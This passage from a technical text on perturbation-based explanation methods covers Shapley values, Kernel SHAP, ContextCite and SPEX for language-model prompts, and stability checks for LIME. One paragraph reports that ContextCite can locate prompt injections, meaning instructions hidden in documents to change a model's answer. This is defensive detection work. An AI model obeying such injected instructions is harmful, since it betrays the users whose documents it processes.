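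RISE is still used as a baseline for methods that use the model's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) runs it with 4,000 masks on each classifier. If a gradient-based method does no better than RISE, access to the network's internals has not made its explanations more faithful.

### The Shapley value

RISE measures what a part adds to inputs that have lost about half of their other parts. The Shapley value measures this across the whole range, from inputs with no other parts to inputs with all of them. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the parts of the input, and the payoff is the score.

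To compute Shapley values, we start with every part removed, then put the parts back one at a time and record how much the score rises with each. A part's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. For OR, whichever of A and B comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. A comes before B in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. For AND, whichever comes second adds 1, so each again gets 0.5. C adds nothing in any order and gets zero.

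For d parts, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of parts that don't include i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The weight is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i in a random order. Occlusion is the single term in which all the other parts are already present, with a weight of 1/d.

The game theorist Guillermo Owen gave an equivalent formula that relates the Shapley value to RISE. In it, the Shapley value of part i is the average amount i adds when each other part is kept with probability t, averaged again over all values of t from 0 to 1. On average, A adds t for AND (the probability that B is present) and 1 − t for OR (the probability that B is missing). Both average 0.5 over t, so A has the same Shapley value in both classifiers. Masks with one well-chosen keep probability would distinguish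 the classifiers. For example, at t = 0.8, A adds 0.8 for AND and 0.2 for OR.

Averaging over t helps when a classifier needs many parts at once. In the earlier example of ten required superpixels, each one adds t^9 to the expected score. This averages 0.1 over the whole range of t, so the Shapley value divides the score of 1 equally among the ten superpixels. LIME's coefficient for each is about 0.002.

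### Completeness and linearity

The Shapley values of all the parts add up to

v(all parts) − v(no parts),

the score of the full input minus the baseline, which is the score with every part removed. This property is completeness, and it is what allows readers to treat the attributions as shares. Occlusion lacks it, as its results for AND and OR showed. The second property, linearity, means that if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

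Shapley proved that only one rule has both properties, gives interchangeable parts equal credit, and gives no credit to parts that never change the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* outlines the proof. If a function is the AND of k parts, completeness and equal credit require each part to get 1/k. Any v with a baseline of zero is a weighted sum of such AND functions (counting a single part as an AND of one), so linearity determines the attributions for every other v. For example, A OR B equals A + B − (A AND B), so A gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

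The proof takes v as given. Suppose A is a black patch and the replacement is also black, so "removing" A leaves it in place. For AND, restoring B then always adds 1 and restoring A adds nothing, so B gets the whole score. The attributions still add up to 1, but they now compare the full image with one that lacks only B.

A part's share also depends on which other parts the investigator lists. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a table that contains column B twice. If the removal rule fills in a missing copy from the remaining one, either copy is enough to know B. This duplication raises A's Shapley value from 1/2 to 2/3 for AND and lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3 for OR, although the predictions are unchanged.

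Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. In one example, a sickness score was 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. Whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5 and the other lowers it by 3, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 1. Occlusion would give each one −3. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME, but Lundberg and Lee had asked them to assign credit for the total, which is the problem Shapley values are designed to solve. Occlusion is the better method for someone who wants to know whether curing only the cough would lower the score, because its −3 means that the score would rise by 3.

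### Kernel SHAP

SHAP applies Shapley values to a model's prediction, usually with the average prediction as the baseline. (Whether to fill in removed columns from all rows or only from similar ones is disputed, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for all rows.) Kernel SHAP fits the same linear surrogate as LIME but changes the weights. A mask that keeps s of the d parts has the weight

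π(s) = (d − 1) / (M_s · s · (d − s)),

where M_s is the number of masks that keep s parts. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty mask, so the surrogate must match both scores exactly. This forces the coefficients to add up to the score minus the baseline. There is no penalty on the size of the coefficients. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the masks gives the Shapley values.

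With only A and B, the full and empty masks require b_A + b_B = 1, and two masks remain to fit. For AND, both score 0, so the fit minimises b_A² + b_B². For OR, both score 1, so it minimises (1 − b_A)² + (1 − b_B)². In both cases, each part gets 0.5.

As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, LIME's weight also depends only on the number of missing parts, which makes the two methods easy to compare. The table shows both methods' weights for ten parts, with LIME at the default settings of its image version. The shares account for the number of masks of each size.

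| Parts kept | LIME: weight per mask | LIME: share of total | Kernel SHAP: weight per mask | Kernel SHAP: share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.98 | 2% | 0.1000 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.91 | 8% | 0.0125 | 11% |
| 7 | 0.81 | 19% | 0.0036 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 27% | 0.0018 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.0014 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 14% | 0.0018 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 5% | 0.0036 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1% | 0.0125 | 11% |
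| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05% | 0.1000 | 20% |

As with 60 superpixels, LIME's fit depends mostly on masks that remove about half the parts, and those keeping four to seven parts get about 85% of the total weight. Kernel SHAP puts 39% of its weight on masks that remove or keep a single part, which show most directly what each part does when the others are all present or all absent.

Nearly half of Kernel SHAP's weight goes to masks that keep fewer than half of the parts, compared with about a fifth of LIME's. This is a problem for photographs because, as Jain and colleagues found, ResNet-50 labels them unreliably when many patches are blacked out. Kernel SHAP's attributions therefore depend heavily on unreliable labels unless the removed parts are replaced with something realistic.

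### Query costs and approximations

Computing exact Shapley values for an input with d parts requires scoring all 2^d masks. That is 16,384 queries for 14 parts, about a million for 20, and about 10^18 for 60 superpixels.

The simplest approximation is to sample random orders. Each order takes about one query per part and yields one measurement for every part. For the earlier classifier that needs ten of 60 superpixels at once, every order gives a credit of 1 to whichever of the ten is added last. After 100 orders, or about 6,000 queries, each of the ten would have an attribution of about 0.1, with a standard error of 0.03.

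Kernel SHAP uses every query to estimate all the attributions together. It draws masks at random in proportion to their weights and counts them equally in the fit. The SHAP software improves on this by pairing each mask with its opposite, which keeps only the parts the first removed, and by avoiding repeated masks.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) changed how the masks are drawn. Its method, Leverage SHAP, first picks how many parts to keep, with every number from 1 to d − 1 equally likely, and then picks the parts at random. With ten parts, each row of the table above would get 11% of the samples. The fit corrects for the changed sampling, so the target is still the Shapley value. Musco and Witter proved that a number of queries roughly proportional to d log d is enough to bring the fit close to the best possible one.

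Musco and Witter report that Leverage SHAP roughly halves the squared error of the SHAP software, which means typical errors shrink by only about 30%. On the Communities dataset, with ten queries per part, the median error was about 30% of the length of the true attribution vector for plain Kernel SHAP, 13% for the SHAP software and 10% for Leverage SHAP. Most of the gain over plain Kernel SHAP therefore came from improvements the software already had. Pairing alone cut Leverage SHAP's squared error by at least three quarters.

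*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) explains why pairing works so well. The method adds terms for combinations of parts to the surrogate, such as the A AND B term needed to represent OR, and then divides each term's coefficient equally among its parts. The paper proves that Kernel SHAP with paired masks gives the same attributions as a surrogate with a term for every pair of parts, without fitting those terms. *Shapley Values* (Mayer and Wüthrich, 2025) had already shown that paired sampling gives exact results for models in which parts interact at most in pairs.

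Adding terms for groups of three improves the estimates further, but the number of terms grows quickly. A surrogate with all the terms up to groups of three has 469 coefficients for 14 parts and 36,050 for 60, and fitting it takes more queries than it has coefficients. Fumagalli and colleagues compared methods on 15 problems with budgets of up to 20,000 queries. The terms for groups of three gave the best results on five tabular datasets with 8 to 30 columns, but only modest gains with 60 or more parts. RegressionMSR, which fits boosted decision trees to the scores, was the only competing method that did about as well. It had an advantage on the tabular problems because the models being explained were also made of trees, and it did badly on one of the two synthetic problems.

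Recent theoretical results differ on how much Leverage SHAP's sampling helps. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that on the order of d log⁴ d queries are enough for Kernel SHAP and d log² d for Leverage SHAP. *Adalina* (2026) studies a different version of Kernel SHAP and gets the same order, d log d, with either way of sampling. These are upper bounds, so they don't show which method is better in practice. *Adalina*'s bounds also imply that halving the error takes four times as many queries. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies similar weights to Owen's formula, spreading the samples at each keep probability more evenly over masks of different sizes.

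### Choosing a method

The table compares all five methods on the AND and OR classifiers with the irrelevant part C. The LIME values come from a fit to all eight masks, without the ridge penalty.

| Method | AND: A, B, C | OR: A, B, C | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | One query per part, plus one |
| LIME, default image width | 0.77, 0.77, 0.01 | 0.23, 0.23, −0.01 | 1,000 queries |
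| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1,000 queries |
| Mask search, deletion | Removes A or B | Removes A and B | Hundreds of gradient steps |
| Mask search, preservation | Keeps A and B | Keeps A or B | Hundreds of gradient steps |
| RISE | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 1, 0.75 | 4,000 to 8,000 queries |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2^d queries, or about 10 or more per part with sampling |

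Adding C to the list lowers LIME's default coefficients for A and B from 1.00 to 0.77 for AND and raises them from 0.00 to 0.23 for OR. C also gets a small attribution. The Shapley values of A and B stay the same. With a narrow enough kernel, LIME would match occlusion again, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes.

Occlusion is the best place to start, because it needs only one query per part and shows what would happen if that part were missing. Testing each part alone is worth another query per part. Removing one part of an AND changes the output, but that part alone has no effect, while one part of an OR is enough alone and makes no difference when removed. The two tests together can therefore distinguish classifiers that Shapley values cannot. They still miss a classifier that needs any two of three parts, since removing one part changes nothing and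 one part alone has no effect, yet each part has a Shapley value of 1/3.

Mask search is the right choice for finding a small region that is enough to keep or destroy a prediction. With gradients, it can work at close to pixel level. Without them, the alternatives are ReX and the search by Carter and colleagues, which need either larger parts or many queries.

Shapley values are a good choice for dividing a score among parts of the input, such as the columns of a loan application. With up to about 14 parts, computing exact values is practical if each query takes little compute. With more parts, Kernel SHAP with paired masks is a good default, and Leverage SHAP is a modest improvement.

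For 60 superpixels, Kernel SHAP at ten queries per part needs 600 queries, fewer than LIME's default of 1,000, and it doesn't require choosing a kernel width. LIME makes more sense when nearly blank inputs would mislead the classifier, or when a reader wants a short list of words and the investigator can compare several widths. RISE is useful for photographs that don't divide sensibly into superpixels, if the investigator can run several thousand queries. With only a few hundred, an investigator will usually learn more from occluding large patches than from a noisy RISE map.

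## Explaining a language model's output by removing parts of its prompt

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Companies offer many of the strongest models only through an interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that this rules out explanation methods that need gradients or activations (the values passed between a network's layers). A user can still delete a sentence from the prompt and run the model again, which is all a perturbation method requires.

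Removing parts of a prompt works much like removing parts of a classifier's input. The parts are words, sentences or whole documents. A document that has lost a few sentences usually still reads as ordinary text, so it is less likely to be off-distribution than a photograph with grey holes. Measuring the effect on the output is harder, because a free-form answer has no class score and an investigator first has to turn each answer into a number.

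### Substitutes for the class score

The most precise substitute is the log-probability of the original answer:

log p(answer) = Σ_t log p(token t | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer).

The investigator deletes part of the prompt, supplies the original answer unchanged, and measures the probability the model now assigns to that answer. The model generates nothing new, so the measurement involves no randomness. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses random sampling only to choose the answer to explain, which is the most frequent one in 500 runs, and then scores that answer's tokens.

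This method works only if the interface gives probabilities for a text of the user's choosing. If it returns only text, the investigator has to generate a new answer for each altered prompt and compare it with the original. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried five such comparisons, including BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by meaning, and one using a model that estimates whether one answer implies the other. None ranked the parts of the input quite as the log-probability did, though BERTScore came closest on news summaries. The researchers recommend using the log-probability wherever it is available.

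Cruder comparisons can score sentences with opposite meanings as more alike than sentences with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of word counts is 0.89 for "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe", but only 0.22 for "The drug is safe" and "The medicine poses no danger".

A second language model can also rate each new answer. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids this because repeated ratings of whole answers make the attributions unstable. It splits the original answer into key points and has a model judge how well each source supports each point. The resulting attributions are more stable, but a source can support a point that the answering model took from somewhere else.

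For short answers, such as a number or "yes", the investigator can run each prompt many times and record how often the original answer comes back. This share is a noisy estimate when there are few runs. If the true share is one half, ten runs estimate it with a standard error of 0.16, and the difference between two such prompts has a standard error of 0.22. Reducing the error in the difference to 0.05 takes 200 runs of each prompt.

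*llmSHAP* (2025) explains that random answers also disturb Shapley values, because the same combination of parts can get a different value each time. Storing the first answer for each combination and reusing it makes the attributions add up again. But each stored answer is still one random draw, so an irrelevant sentence can get credit by chance.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies LIME's method to a model that answers a question from documents in its prompt, to find the sentences that caused a statement in the answer. These may differ from the sentences that support the statement. For example, if the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence caused the statement even though nothing in the documents supports it.

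The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Keep each sentence with probability 1/2 and delete the rest.
3. Compute the probability p of the original answer given what remains, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit for a linear formula to overshoot.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear surrogate with the Lasso, and use its coefficients as attributions.

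All the masks have equal weight, so this is LIME with an infinitely wide kernel. To explain one statement within a longer answer, the investigator uses only the probability of that statement, given the text before it. The investigator can reuse the same queries for every statement.

In one example, 32 queries were enough to estimate the effects of 98 context sentences about Antarctica. Ordinary least squares cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, but the Lasso can if most of them are zero. If k of the d sentences matter, the number of queries required grows roughly with k log d. Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and found that few changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

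The ContextCite paper tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test deleted the one, three or five top-ranked sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. The other deleted random sets of sentences and checked whether the attributions ranked the effects correctly. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, semantic similarity and leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to sentences. Leave-one-out needs a query for every sentence, and the articles in one dataset had 166 sentences on average.

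*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) repeats both tests with Llama 3 8B and two newer models. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, first for ContextCite and then for AttriBoT, a fast approximation to leave-one-out.

| Model | TyDi QA (questions on one article) | HotpotQA (questions on several) | CNN/DailyMail (summaries) |
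|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.87 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.84 |

ContextCite scores highest in every setting on this test, but the test uses the same kind of random deletions that the surrogate learns from. AttriBoT can do better on the deletion test. With Qwen3 8B on TyDi QA, deleting the sentence AttriBoT ranked highest lowered the log-probability by 99.8, compared with 61.7 for ContextCite's top sentence.

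One practical use is finding prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to change the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples. In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a man who set himself on fire to protest against the Vietnam War. The model refused even without the injected text.

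### Where ContextCite's attributions mislead

Repeated information causes the OR problem again. If five sentences state the same fact, the answer may change only when all five are missing, which happens in about one of every 32 random masks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting a few masks aside to check the surrogate's predictions, but so few masks would rarely include that case.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences around it. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

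Attribution can also fail when one part of the answer depends on an earlier part. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the sentence before it, which stays in place when the investigator deletes the source from the prompt. The source's attribution score for the age may therefore be close to zero. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deals with such indirect effects by tracing influence through the generated text. In one of its examples, the graph identified all three prompt sentences that held the needed information, while direct attribution identified one.

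A model may also know a fact from its training. Trinh and colleagues trained models further on cybersecurity documents, then gave them passages from those documents alongside unfamiliar ones. The training changed the ranking of passages considerably, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56 between the old and new rankings, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, since the passage supports the answer as well as before. But the passage and the trained knowledge are like the two parts of an OR, since either can be enough for the answer, and the investigator can delete only the passage. A score near zero correctly describes the effect of deleting the text, but it doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant to the answer.

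### Finding combinations of words

A linear surrogate has no term for two parts acting together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite predicted the effects of deletions less accurately when the parts were single words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do. For instance, in the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair.

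Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the score as a sum with one term for every set S of parts:

v(z) = Σ_S F(S) × (−1)^(number of parts in S that z keeps).

The terms for A alone and B alone are each −1/4 for both AND and OR, so a wide-kernel LIME cannot distinguish AND from OR. The term for the pair does distinguish them, because it is +1/4 for AND and −1/4 for OR.

A 100-word prompt has 2^100 terms, and SPEX can work only if nearly all of them are close to zero. It chooses its masks so that the terms combine into a few hundred sums. When a sum contains just one large term, shifting the masks in a planned way flips that term's sign in a pattern that identifies its words. The patterns come from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) supports the assumption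 that few terms are large, since the largest 3% to 5% nearly reproduced a model's output on every masked input. For long inputs, though, 3% of the terms would still be an enormous number.

Kang and colleagues checked SPEX's predictions on 10,000 new random masks per input. On inputs of up to about 1,000 parts, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score each part separately. They also used it to study a wrong answer from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The prompt changed the usual trolley puzzle so that the trolley was heading away from the five people, yet the model rejected "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer as a group, which suggests that the model was responding to the usual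 version of the puzzle. Rewording the story without those four words would test this directly.

SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a set of words has a large term, more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one of its words also have one. Boosted decision trees, which add one split at a time, are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the scores of random masks and extracts the terms from them. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a Lasso fit like ContextCite's. When the parts are sentences, whose effects often simply add up, ContextCite with 32 queries is the better choice.

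### Methods that need only text

MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores whole sentences first, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. One version fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but removes only a few parts at a time and limits the queries to a small multiple of the number of parts.

They tested this version on Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model they could access only through an interface, by removing the top-ranked parts of news articles and measuring how much the summaries changed. The version scored 21.3 and 31.7 on two datasets (higher is better), modestly above the SHAP software's method for text, which scored 20.0 and 30.7, and leave-one-out, which scored 18.4 and 28.3. In a separate study, 88 machine-learning practitioners judged explanations based on BERTScore to be more faithful than those based on log-probability.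 The participants did not measure the model's responses, so their judgments are evidence of which highlighting looks convincing.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) runs the prompt with each word removed in turn, then with some random combinations of words removed. It compares each answer with the full prompt's answer by the words they share, giving rarer words more weight. A word's attribution is the average similarity with the word present minus the average with it absent. Despite the method's name, this attribution is not the Shapley value. If the method runs every combination, the attribution equals LIME's coefficient with a very wide kernel, so it shrinks in the same way when an answer needs many words at once.

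gSMILE, the version of SMILE for generative models, measures the change in output with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. It gives more weight to prompts close to the original and fits a linear surrogate. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* applies it to GPT, Llama and Claude models, and *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) found it more stable than LIME and BayLIME, with a better fit to the black box.

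### Comparison with the reasons a model gives

Asking the model which parts of the prompt mattered takes less computation than removing them. Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared the two approaches by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether each method rated them below the real words. On average, the real words scored higher by 0.033 with TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words and 0.017 with random ratings, so the model's own ratings were barely better than chance. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) ran a similar test on code, with GPT-4.1-Nano among the models. Its Shapley method always did at least as well as a language model's ratings, but the difference was sometimes small, with the inserted words typically scoring 0 under the Shapley method and 0.01 to 0.02 under the language model's ratings. Both tests assume that the inserted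 words have no effect. If a random word does distract the model, an accurate method will rate that word highly and do worse on the test.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, avoid that assumption by measuring the effect. They run the original and the edited prompt several times, then ask the model separately whether the edit would change its answer. In one arithmetic problem, adding a short misleading statement changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models predicted no change. They also ask models which part of a prompt would matter most if removed, which is what leave-one-out measures. Across the benchmark's tasks, 18 models did better than simple guessing but were far from perfect.

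Some of those errors may be measurement noise. In a coding example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an explicit loop in two of five runs before an edit and in all five after it. Zeng and colleagues label an edit by whether the majority answer changes. If a model wrote loops 40% of the time under both prompts, five runs of each would give different majorities 43% of the time, even though the edit had no effect.

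Correct predictions don't show that a model can observe its own reasoning. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on this task, Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, which points to general knowledge of how language models respond. (In another pair, each model did predict itself best.)

A model's stated reasons can also conflict with each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked models to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, rate the importance of each field, and suggest changes that would reverse the decision. ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 often suggested changing fields they had rated as unimportant. Claude 4.6 was more consistent, but consistent explanations can still be wrong about what affects the answer.

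A stated reason may be right even when a perturbation method contradicts it. If the reason is a fact that appears twice in the prompt, leave-one-out gives each copy a score of zero because the other copy remains. A fair test would delete both copies at once.

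## Checking that an explanation is stable and faithful to the model

A perturbation method always returns a list or a heat map, even when the numbers behind it are mostly noise. It makes sense to start with the checks that take little compute, because if a second run gives a different explanation, there is little point in testing whether the first one was faithful.

### Running the method again

The simplest check is to explain the same prediction again with a new random seed. Suppose a photograph of a dog has 60 superpixels, and two runs of LIME give these top fives:

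| Rank | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Face, 0.31 | Face, 0.29 |
| 2 | Ear, 0.18 | Ear, 0.20 |
| 3 | Chest, 0.12 | Chest, 0.11 |
| 4 | Ball, 0.04 | Fence, 0.05 |
| 5 | Grass, 0.03 | Tail, 0.04 |

The two lists share three parts out of seven distinct parts in total, so their overlap (the Jaccard index) is 3/7, or 0.43. The overlap between two random lists would average about 0.05. The top three parts match exactly, so an investigator could report those three and drop the rest. A change in the top part between runs would be much more worrying, as would a large attribution that switches between positive and negative.

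Overlap ignores the order of the parts. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead uses the average rank correlation between runs, which depends on the order of all the parts. This can make an explanation look less stable than it is, because dozens of parts with attributions near zero will change rank at random.

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures of how well repeated LIME runs agree. The Variables Stability Index is the share of listed features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient overlap between two runs. The paper tested LIME on a credit-scoring model with 20 features, running it ten times and listing seven features each time, which took about ten seconds on a laptop. One choice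 of kernel width and ridge penalty gave consistent explanations, while another gave a different explanation on every run.

The first index would be about 35% by chance alone, because two random choices of seven columns out of 20 share 2.45 on average. For the second index, correctly calculated 95% intervals should overlap in about 99% of pairs, however wide they are, because two runs with the same settings estimate nearly the same quantity. The second index can therefore be high even when the coefficients are very imprecise, so the width of the intervals is worth reporting too.

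If the runs differ, more samples are needed, about four times as many to halve the noise. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number until the explanations stopped changing much, and settled on 3,000 samples for LIME on tabular data and 500 on short news texts. The earlier runs can be reused, since fitting one surrogate to the stored scores from ten runs is equivalent to one run with ten times as many samples.

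The investigator should refit the surrogate at several kernel widths, because changing the width can reverse a coefficient's sign. If it does, the investigator should report the width with the result.

### How much LIME varies in practice

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME in 2016 as "fairly robust to sampling noise". Later measurements of this robustness vary widely with the data and settings.

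In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) looked at three sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations: random sampling, the choice of settings, and differences between inputs. To study the first two, they made synthetic data with eight features. A decision tree sorted the points into six groups, and in each group three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group. The selected features varied between runs. LIME also mostly picked the features that sorted the points into groups, and in several groups it missed the ones that determined the label, an error that repeating the runs could not reveal. For one of those points, LIME found the right features when they drew the samples ten times closer to it, because the original setting covered a much larger neighbourhood than they wanted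 to explain.

Their evidence for the third source is less convincing. They explained two posts from online newsgroups, using a text classifier with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME consistently chose the relevant words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", while for the other it chose uninformative words. But the classifier may have relied on those uninformative words, in which case LIME's explanation was correct.

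More recent measurements mostly show good but imperfect agreement between repeated runs of LIME. *ITL-LIME* (2025) reports overlaps of 0.79 and 0.87 for standard LIME in two settings, compared with 0.97 and 0.99 for the version of S-LIME that sets its sample size automatically. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs and measured how well the runs agreed on the order of the ten most important superpixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.889 when hidden superpixels were filled with LIME's average colours, 0.852 with LaMa and 0.723 with an older generative fill.

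For tabular data, stability can depend heavily on how LIME draws the altered inputs. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, ran each setting 30 times on classifiers that detect network attacks. With a decision tree as the surrogate, the top-ten overlap was 0.71 for one classifier with samples from a bell-shaped distribution, and 0.99 for another with samples from a heavily skewed one. Random lists would overlap by about 0.2. They explained only three test cases per classifier, so these figures are better evidence that stability can vary widely than that any one distribution is best.

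Stability scores also depend on the index used, so they mean little to a reader who doesn't know how that index works. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) applies an index that gives more weight to changes among the top-ranked columns. For a random forest that predicts which employees will leave, LIME's explanations scored 0.745 on this index but only 0.290 on an unweighted baseline.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured how far down a feature ranking a reader can trust the order. They ran each method 50 times on the same input and looked at the spread of each feature's attributions. A ranking is reliable down to position k if the spreads of the top k features barely overlap. If two features' average attributions differ by one standard deviation of the run-to-run noise, a single run would put them in the wrong order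 about 24% of the time (assuming bell-shaped noise). With a difference of two standard deviations, this falls to 8%.

On four tabular datasets, SHAP's rankings were usually reliable further down the list of features than LIME's. On the heart disease data, for example, SHAP did at least as well as LIME for 74% of inputs, while LIME did at least as well as SHAP for 36%. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave practically the same attributions every time, as one would expect when a table has so few columns that SHAP can query nearly every combination of them.

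Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, so stability alone is easy to achieve. Visani and colleagues warn that a stable explanation may still match the model poorly, so *OptiLIME* (2020) balances stability against fit.

### Reading the surrogate's error

Methods that fit a surrogate, such as LIME and ContextCite, allow a direct check of how well the surrogate imitates the black box. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating this from the altered inputs and showing the estimate to the user.

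A quick test is to compare the surrogate's prediction for the unaltered input with the classifier's actual score. For the earlier AND and OR classifiers, the wide-kernel surrogates predict 0.75 and 1.25, while both actual scores are 1. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the prediction of 1.25 is a clear sign that something is missing from the surrogate's formula.

The next measures to check are R-squared and the average weighted error. Both are necessary because R-squared is also low when the classifier's score hardly changes near the input. In the experiments on network attacks, the R-squared of LIME's usual linear surrogate fell as low as 0.047. That surrogate accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the scores, so its coefficients could not have usefully described the classifier. Decision-tree surrogates had R-squared values close to 1.000 in several settings. Such a high value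 is impressive only when measured on altered inputs that were not used to fit the tree, because a large enough tree can memorise the samples it was fitted to.

A surrogate can fit new altered inputs very well and still describe the classifier poorly on real ones. Suppose only 5% of the altered rows describe realistic people, and the rest are impossible combinations like Patel's 17-year-old with a doctorate. A surrogate could fit the impossible rows perfectly, do no better than a constant guess on the realistic ones, and still have an R-squared of about 0.95. Similarly, if most altered photographs are half grey, a good fit mainly shows that the surrogate can predict how the classifier responds to half-grey images.

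For tabular data, an investigator can test whether the explanation fits real data by taking real rows similar to the person's, converting them to the surrogate's coding, and comparing the surrogate's predictions with the classifier's scores. If the error is much larger on these rows than on the altered ones, the explanation describes the altered data better than the real data. There is no such simple test for photographs, because no real photograph corresponds to a mask.

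### Tests with a known answer

The clearest test of an explanation method uses a model whose workings are already known. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two kinds of readable model, logistic regression and decision trees, to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative using at most ten words per prediction. They had LIME list ten words for each test review and measured recall, the share of the words used by the model that were on LIME's list. Recall was over 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews.

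A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect. Occlusion has the same problem with OR.

The result shows that LIME can find the right words under favourable conditions. The models were simple, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 samples per explanation, three times the software's current default for text. Recall also doesn't measure how many irrelevant words an explanation includes. If a model used only four words in a review, a list of those four and six irrelevant ones would still have a recall of 100%.

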